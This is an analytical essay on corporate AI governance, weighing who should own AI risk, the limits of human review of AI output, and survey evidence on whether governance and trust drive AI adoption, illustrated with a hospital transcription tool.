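A hospital with dozens of business owners still needs someone to maintain the policy and resolve disagreements between the owners and the committee. The privacy team often ends up doing much of this work. AdExchanger reported that 67% of respondents in IAPP's research said the privacy function had primary responsibility for AI governance, but it also reported Casovan's caution that surveying privacy professionals introduces some bias. IT managers might well have answered differently. Troester-Falk's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* reports that 68% of privacy professionals in another IAPP survey, for 2025–26, had taken on AI governance duties.

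The best reason to choose the privacy team is that it already knows how to do much of the job. Troester-Falk, who founded a privacy business, points out that privacy staff have spent years assessing vendors, documenting decisions and examining how an organisation uses personal data. They do need to extend some of that knowledge. If a patient asks the hospital to delete a recording, a privacy officer knows how to find the file, but must also ask whether the vendor trained a model on it, because removing the recording's influence could mean retraining the model. Data scientists should test for bias and security staff for attacks, but privacy teams often absorb this work because no one else has claimed it.

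Trustible worked with researchers at Harvard University to survey privacy professionals who had successfully taken on AI governance. Trustible's *The Trust Gap Will Be The Biggest Barrier Towards AI Adoption* (2024) summarised their white paper:

- AI can make money for a business, so deadlines may be tighter and the people involved more demanding.
- Technical skills may be hard to acquire while the technology changes so fast.
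- AI development practices are often immature, and the culture of development teams is difficult to change.
- Risk depends heavily on context and on the use case.

The last point matches what Kierce says about use cases. The survey covered only people who had made the change successfully, so it can't measure how often privacy staff struggle or fail in the new role. Even these people found the technical side difficult, which supports Troester-Falk's advice to hand some of it to others. Another obstacle is that 48% of companies in the research Casovan discussed lacked the budget and resources to invest in governance professionals.

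In IT Brew's *Who owns AI governance (and is it IT)?*, Rohan Sen of the accounting firm PwC recommended giving a chief risk, compliance or privacy officer the power to "break ties" after the committee has given its views. Nathan Olson of the advisory firm Baker Tilly preferred to leave ownership with the group, under a charter that spells out each team's responsibilities. Sen's proposal deals better with deadlock, but the officer may lean towards refusing projects, because an organisation usually blames a risk officer for a harmful approval and seldom for a useful project that never started.

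A chief AI officer, by contrast, is likely to favor faster adoption. Companies usually want the person in this post to set AI strategy, manage the budget and speed up adoption, according to *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) by BSI, the British standards body. BSI mentions HSBC and Deloitte among the companies that have appointed one. The best argument for making this officer responsible for AI risk is that one senior person understands the technology and has the money to fix problems. But that person may then be judging the risks of projects they have promised will succeed, which makes an independent risk function more important.

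The chief executive can overrule both the risk officer and the head of a business unit, and already has to weigh profit against risk. In BSI's 2025 survey of more than 850 business leaders in eight countries, 31% of chief executives said they were primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and risk. A chief executive can't personally supervise hundreds of use cases, so it makes most sense for them to own the overall policy and a few very serious decisions, and for business owners to handle the rest.

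Committees are common under all these arrangements. BSI cites a March 2026 study by the research firm Foundry, based on 662 IT leaders and 249 business users, in which 83% of organisations had an AI steering committee or taskforce or intended to set one up. Only 53% had a formal process for approving AI, so some organisations had or planned a committee but lacked such a process.

BSI found little evidence that any of these models consistently outperforms the others or best prevents failures. An organisation can therefore reasonably choose whoever already has the authority to enforce decisions to own AI risk. FinCo's experience suggests that this person should also have to report how long decisions take as well as what has gone wrong. Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend tracking both.

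### Can people catch the mistakes?

Whoever owns a system depends on the people who use it every day to notice its errors. Many policies therefore require a "human in the loop", someone who checks what the AI produces before it takes effect. Kierce told CHAI that this person needs training to know when to overrule the AI. Few companies seem to have written rules for these checks. BSI cites a study of 3,000 companies in which 12% had policies on human oversight of AI.

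The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without questioning it. Trustible's team discussed a survey of 319 professionals by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, in which many described moving from doing a task to supervising it. They often skipped checks, especially on routine work, but thought more critically when they were aware of possible harm. A hospital's training course should therefore probably show doctors a real transcript with a wrong dose instead of telling them that AI can be wrong.

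Training also poses a problem for Kierce's main argument. He told CHAI that AI literacy is a key factor in enabling adoption, but his company's newsletter noted that greater literacy reduces over-reliance and can make people less receptive to AI and make supervising it feel like more work. Both could be true, because committee members who understand a tool may approve it sooner, while users who understand it may use it less often. A fall in use after training could then mean that the training worked.

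Even well-trained people find it hard to watch for rare mistakes. Suppose the transcription tool makes a serious error in one of every 200 notes, and a doctor signs 20 notes a day and spends two minutes checking each one. The doctor will spend 40 minutes a day checking and will come across a serious error about once every ten working days. If a better model cuts the error rate to one in 2,000, that becomes once every 100 working days. Patients are safer overall, but the doctor has even less reason to read closely, and the checking still takes 40 minutes a day.

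Compliance specialists have grown more sceptical of these checks. Hodge (September 2026), in *Don't overestimate the value of 'human in the loop' for AI governance*, reported experts' doubts and asked which human should do the checking, and whether one person is enough. Serine (2026), in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?*, argues that the people in the loop must have real power to act. A junior doctor has very little such power if each rejected note puts them behind schedule, even when the policy allows them to reject it.

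Trustible's *AI Hallucinations are Increasing* (2025) notes that the law may require organisations to keep a human check in any case. It also recommends adding a second model to look for likely inventions in the first one's output. A healthcare organisation in the MIT briefing does something similar, passing all traffic to its language models through a service that logs each exchange, checks the output for invented content and filters out policy violations. At the hospital, such a filter could direct doctors to the doubtful passages and save much of the 40 minutes. Doctors would probably then read the unmarked passages less carefully, so the hospital should find out how many wrong doses the filter misses before anyone relies on it.

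## Whether governance and trust increase adoption: the evidence

In March 2024, the month Kierce first called governance an accelerant of adoption, Trustible wrote in its newsletter that public distrust would be the main barrier to adopting AI. It relied on polls by Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust in institutions. Over five years, trust in AI companies had fallen from 61% to 53% worldwide and from 50% to 35% in the United States. People who were not enthusiastic about AI told Edelman they would feel better about it if they understood it more, were sure that businesses tested it thoroughly, and knew that someone had considered the people it might harm. Trustible concluded that people would trust and embrace AI more if organisations set up governance programmes.

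That goes further than the poll, because people who feel better about a technology won't necessarily use it more. Edelman's trust figures also concerned AI companies, while most of Trustible's customers are organisations such as hospitals and insurers that use AI in their work, and a patient may distrust the maker of a chatbot but still trust the hospital that uses it.

In 2025 Trustible cited an Axios Harris poll in which 77% of Americans preferred that AI be developed slowly and carefully, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% preferred speed, even if it led to mistakes. The poll was about how companies should develop AI, and someone can want them to slow down but still use a chatbot every day.

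In a more recent five-country poll, from November 2025, Edelman (2025) found that 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it. Results were similar in Britain (46% to 18%) and Germany (42% to 16%). But in China 54% embraced it and 10% rejected it, and Brazilians also leaned in favour. Jones (2026) reports in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* that trust in technology companies then fell by another three percentage points worldwide going into 2026. If distrust were the main barrier to adoption, AI use in countries like the United States should have stalled.

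### Use rose as trust fell

Between November 2024 and January 2025, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about both their trust in AI and their use of it (*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The University of Melbourne team ran the study independently, though KPMG helped to pay for it. They found that 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

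For 17 of the countries, the team could compare the answers with a survey from late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT.

| Average across 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Are willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| Feel worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |
| Employees who say their organisation uses AI | 34% | 71% |

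AI use might have risen even faster if trust had not fallen. But distrust is very unlikely to have been the main barrier in those two years, because the share of employees reporting that their organisation used AI doubled.

Within the later survey, people who trusted AI more did use it more. The correlation was 0.48, so differences in trust statistically account for about 23% of the differences in use. This is the best evidence for the argument IAPP's Ashley Casovan makes in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that wider adoption requires trust. However, use could instead lead to trust, since someone whose chatbot saves an hour a day may come to trust it.

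People also have reasons to use tools they don't fully trust. In the Melbourne survey, 65% had faith in AI's technical ability, but only 52% thought it was safe and ethical. An employee may believe that a chatbot writes good emails but doesn't keep data safe, and use it anyway. Half of employees felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. Some people use AI without knowing it. Although 90% of respondents used social media, nearly half were unaware that it involves AI.

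Gartner (2026) reported in March that the share of organisations deploying AI had risen from two in five in 2024 to four in five. But in a Gartner (2026) survey of 1,303 people between January and April, only 22% of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. If distrust is holding organisations back, it is more likely to do so at this later stage, when a tool has to spread beyond a few willing teams. Poor data or weak tools could also hold them back at that stage.

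### Would reassurance change what people do?

The result in the Melbourne study that looks most favorable to Trustible is that 83% of people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if certain safeguards were in place. These included monitoring for accuracy, letting humans override the system, staff training and clear accountability, all of which Kierce recommends. Even for the least popular safeguard, assurance by an independent third party, 74% said it would make them more willing to trust a system.

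The question was probably too easy to agree with, though, since respondents endorsed almost everything on the list and didn't have to choose between a well-monitored tool and a faster or cheaper one. It was also about trust rather than use. In the 17 countries with earlier data, the share who said such safeguards would increase their trust rose from 72% to 80% over the same two years in which use grew. Many people evidently wanted more protection but used AI without it. Only two in five employees said their organisation had a policy on generative AI, and almost half admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules.

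Safeguards also reassure people only if they know about them. In the Melbourne survey, 83% were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country, and fewer than 17% of US respondents were aware of any. This seriously weakens Trustible's prediction that a ban on state AI laws would reduce adoption, because most people would not have known which laws they had lost. They might still have heard about the ban itself, and many Americans want stricter rules. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27% thought it would go too far.

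People who considered existing rules adequate used AI more, with a correlation of 0.45. But few people could name a rule, so some who considered the rules adequate were probably expressing general optimism about AI.

Some distrust has little to do with safeguards. Richard Edelman (2025), who heads the polling firm, described deep unease about how AI will affect jobs. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Edelman's 2026 survey found that 54% of low-income workers expected AI to leave them behind, compared with 31% of high-income workers. A hospital's thorough review of its transcription tool may not reassure the medical secretary who used to type the notes.

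### Why institutions may need more trust than consumers

A consumer can try a free chatbot and stop using it if it disappoints. A hospital that buys the transcription tool may sign a contract for several years, has to answer for harm to patients, and needs several departments to agree. One distrustful security officer can stop the purchase. An insurer must also satisfy a regulator. These buyers can ask a vendor for test results and a history of incidents, which show them governance that consumers never see. A reviewer who trusts those records can approve the tool sooner, so it is hard to tell whether governance increases adoption inside an institution through trust or through faster approval.

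None of the polls above measured this, because they surveyed the public and employees rather than the people who approve purchases. They suggest patients are a smaller obstacle than Edelman's figures on AI companies imply. Healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries in the Melbourne study, and in advanced economies almost four in five people had at least moderate confidence in healthcare institutions to use AI in the public interest. Hospitals therefore start with more trust than technology companies, and have more of it to lose if a tool harms someone.

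In Gillespie and colleagues' model of what drives trust, confidence in institutions and in existing safeguards had the strongest influence, ahead of expected benefits, worries about risk and knowledge of AI. The same model held inside workplaces, where the safeguards included the employer's own governance and training. This supports the first half of Kierce's trust argument, that governance builds trust. But the model uses answers given at one point in time, so it can't show whether employees use more AI after their employer adds safeguards.

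### The Gartner figures Kierce cited

To support the claim that governance is good business, Kierce told the RAI Institute in 2024 that 46% of organisations with AI governance frameworks had seen revenue rise and 30% had seen costs fall. He attributed the figures to "a recent Gartner report" but gave no title or sample size.

Kierce's percentages may come from a survey of 200 IT and data leaders that Gartner ran in early 2023. Winks (2024), in *The Future of AI Governance*, an article for the data software company Atlan, reports that only 12% of those organisations had a dedicated AI governance framework and that 55% had not implemented one. If Kierce's percentages describe the 12%, they rest on 24 organisations, of which about 11 reported higher revenue and seven reported lower costs. If Gartner counted everyone outside the 55%, they rest on about 90 organisations. The percentages may instead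 come from a report on governance frameworks from Gartner's Peer Community, which Monitaur, a seller of governance software, offers on its website. Gartner's *One-Minute Insights* page describes such reports as quick benchmark surveys answered only by members of that community.

Kierce gave these figures without a comparison group. Revenue rises at many companies in an ordinary year, and if it also rose at 46% of companies without a framework, the frameworks made no visible difference. He didn't say that the extra revenue came from AI, either. Even if governance caused all of it, a company can earn more from the AI it already has without adopting any more.

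### Better surveys with the same problem

In a newer survey, Gartner (2025) questioned 360 people at organisations with at least 250 employees in May and June 2025. Organisations that regularly assessed their AI systems were more than three times as likely to report getting high value from generative AI as those that did not. Those that gave employees guidance tailored to their roles were twice as likely to report high value, and those that bought governance products from another company, the kind Kierce sells, were 1.9 times as likely.

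These are large differences, though "three times as likely" could mean a rise from 5% to 15% or from 30% to 90%. Gartner analyst Kjell Carlsson gave a more careful version of Kierce's claim. He said governance can add value, but "it depends on the specific governance practice", because some practices only reduce risk or help with legal compliance.

The largest ratio in the survey, 3.3, is for organisations that could expand generative AI beyond low-risk uses and trusted users. Gartner lists this as a governance practice, but it is close to adoption itself. Counting it as governance makes the link between governance and successful use partly true by definition.

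IAPP and Credo AI's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) draws on the survey that asked most directly about governance and AI use. IAPP ran the survey in spring 2024 and received answers from more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. Of all respondents, 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance, as did nearly 90% of those whose organisations used AI. Half of the organisations using AI for data analysis had an AI governance committee, compared with 9% of those not using AI.

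Firms that use more AI also need more governance, so this isn't clear evidence that governance leads to use, though Kierce might read it that way. The report says that "this data does not show which came first". Its case studies suggest that use often did. Many companies had a written policy but nobody working on it full time, and they hired staff and trained people only after deciding to make AI central to their strategy. Governance sometimes came before use, but this isn't good evidence for Kierce either, because the plan to use AI probably prompted the governance work. Among organisations that expected to start using AI within a year, 76% were already working on governance, against 30% of those not using it.

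Richer firms can also afford both more governance and more AI projects. Organisations with annual revenue below $100 million made up 39% of those not working on AI governance and 15% of those that were. Gartner (2026) partly accounted for size by measuring spending as a share of revenue. In its survey of 353 data and AI leaders, organisations that reported successful AI initiatives spent up to four times as much on foundations as those with poor outcomes. But these foundations included data quality, staff skills and change management as well as governance, so good data could account for most of the success.

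The same difficulty affects the survey that came closest to measuring lasting use. Gartner (2025) found that 45% of organisations with high AI maturity kept AI projects running for at least three years, compared with 20% of those with low maturity. Almost 60% of leaders at high-maturity organisations had centralised their AI strategy, governance, data and infrastructure, so the survey doesn't show how much governance contributed.

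Respondents also judge themselves in most of these surveys. The manager who set up the regular assessments may be the person who tells Gartner that AI is delivering high value. Such judgments can be wrong. In a 2025 study by the research firm IDC, 78% of organisations said they completely trusted their AI systems, but only 40% had the advanced governance practices that would justify that trust, according to SAS, the software company that commissioned the study. If almost half of the confident organisations were too confident about their systems, they may also have been too confident about their returns.

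IDC scored organisations on an index of trustworthy AI and another of business impact, and SAS describes a "direct correlation" between the two. The trustworthiness index measures investment in responsible AI practices, not whether those practices worked. SAS illustrates the finding with two companies that it does not name, though it says the example "isn't a hypothetical". Company A rushes out a customer service system that discriminates against some customers and has to be rebuilt. Company B spends three extra weeks on checks and expands into three new markets. Even in this example, the governed company launches later, so the speed comes from avoiding repairs rather than from quicker approval.

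SAS sells AI and governance tools, Credo AI sells governance software, and Gartner advises clients to invest in both assessments and platforms. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025), which advises companies on responsible AI, published similar results. According to IT Brief Asia's *Responsible AI governance drives business gains but risk gaps persist* (2025), companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees were 34% more likely to report revenue growth and 65% more likely to report cost savings. For example, if 40 of every 100 companies without these measures reported revenue growth, about 54 of every 100 with them did. A sponsor can get a helpful result without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to announce. The KPMG-funded Melbourne study is more credible on this point, because its finding that use grew while trust fell doesn't help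 firms that sell trust-related services.

Across the surveys, governance and successful AI tend to occur together. That is some evidence against the view that governance usually stifles AI, because if it did, heavily governed companies would report worse results. It is much weaker evidence that a company with little AI would gain more by adding governance.

Many companies couldn't tell from their own records whether AI governance increases adoption. In the IAPP survey, 61% of respondents said a lack of tangible metrics was a challenge in reporting on AI governance, yet IAPP and Credo AI open their summary by saying that AI governance "has proved its value to organizations".

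### What Trustible has reported about its customers

Trustible has two customer results that bear on adoption more directly than revenue does. In one, the Fortune 500 maker of consumer goods doubled its number of AI use cases. Trustible said only that this happened "since adopting" its software, so we don't know if it took three months or two years. It also didn't say how many of the added uses were in regular operation. In the same announcement, Trustible said that 38% of its customers were in the Fortune 500 and more than 87% operated globally. Companies like these had the money to expand their use of AI whether or not they bought Trustible's software.

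The other result is the Carahsoft page's claim that Trustible cuts the time needed to "operationalize" a new use case "from weeks or days to hours". The page doesn't name an agency or give the number of cases or the method of measurement. "Operationalize" is also ambiguous. Software could plausibly reduce the time to fill in and route a review to a few hours, especially for a low-risk tool. But putting the hospital's transcription tool into operation would also mean connecting it to patient records, testing it and training doctors, and governance software does little of that work.

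Trustible could test both claims with records its software presumably already holds. For each customer, it could publish the dates when each use case was proposed, decided on and first used regularly, including failed proposals, for the year before and the year after the customer bought the software. This would quantify Kierce's claim to CHAI that governed organisations deploy far more use cases.

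### Before and after, and the cost of delay

Accounts of companies that changed their governance process come closer to a test than surveys do, but the results are mixed. FinCo's approvals stalled after it introduced a comprehensive policy and committees, while the technology company that KPMG advised sped up most of its reviews. Both companies already used AI and had some form of governance by the end, so a survey would have grouped them together. Neither account includes a similar company that left its process alone, and AI tools were improving throughout, so other factors may have contributed to the results.

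A hospital group could produce better evidence than the surveys at little cost. If it wanted all ten of its hospitals to adopt tiered review, it could randomly choose five to start in January, start the other five in July, and compare how many proposals reached regular use in each group during the first half of the year. Richer or more enthusiastic hospitals would then be no more likely to start early, which removes the main weaknesses of the surveys.

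The comparison should include what governance costs. In *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), Gartner projected that effective governance technology could reduce regulatory expenses by 20%. This is a forecast, and the word "effective" makes it hard to disprove, as "done correctly" did for Kierce's 2024 claim. The saving also has to exceed the cost of the software and the staff to run it. A hospital that spends $400,000 a year on regulatory work would save $80,000, and would lose money on this count if the software and staff cost $100,000.

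The doctors' time lost to a slow review can be worth more than the price of the software. If the transcription tool saved each of 50 doctors 20 minutes a day, even after they checked the notes, it would save almost 17 hours every working day. A 45-day review takes about 32 working days, so the hospital would lose roughly 530 hours of doctors' time, compared with about 170 during a two-week review. The faster review would save about 360 hours for this one tool, provided that it caught the same faults. If the longer review would have found that the tool sometimes records the wrong dose, the hospital could easily lose more than it gained from the faster one.
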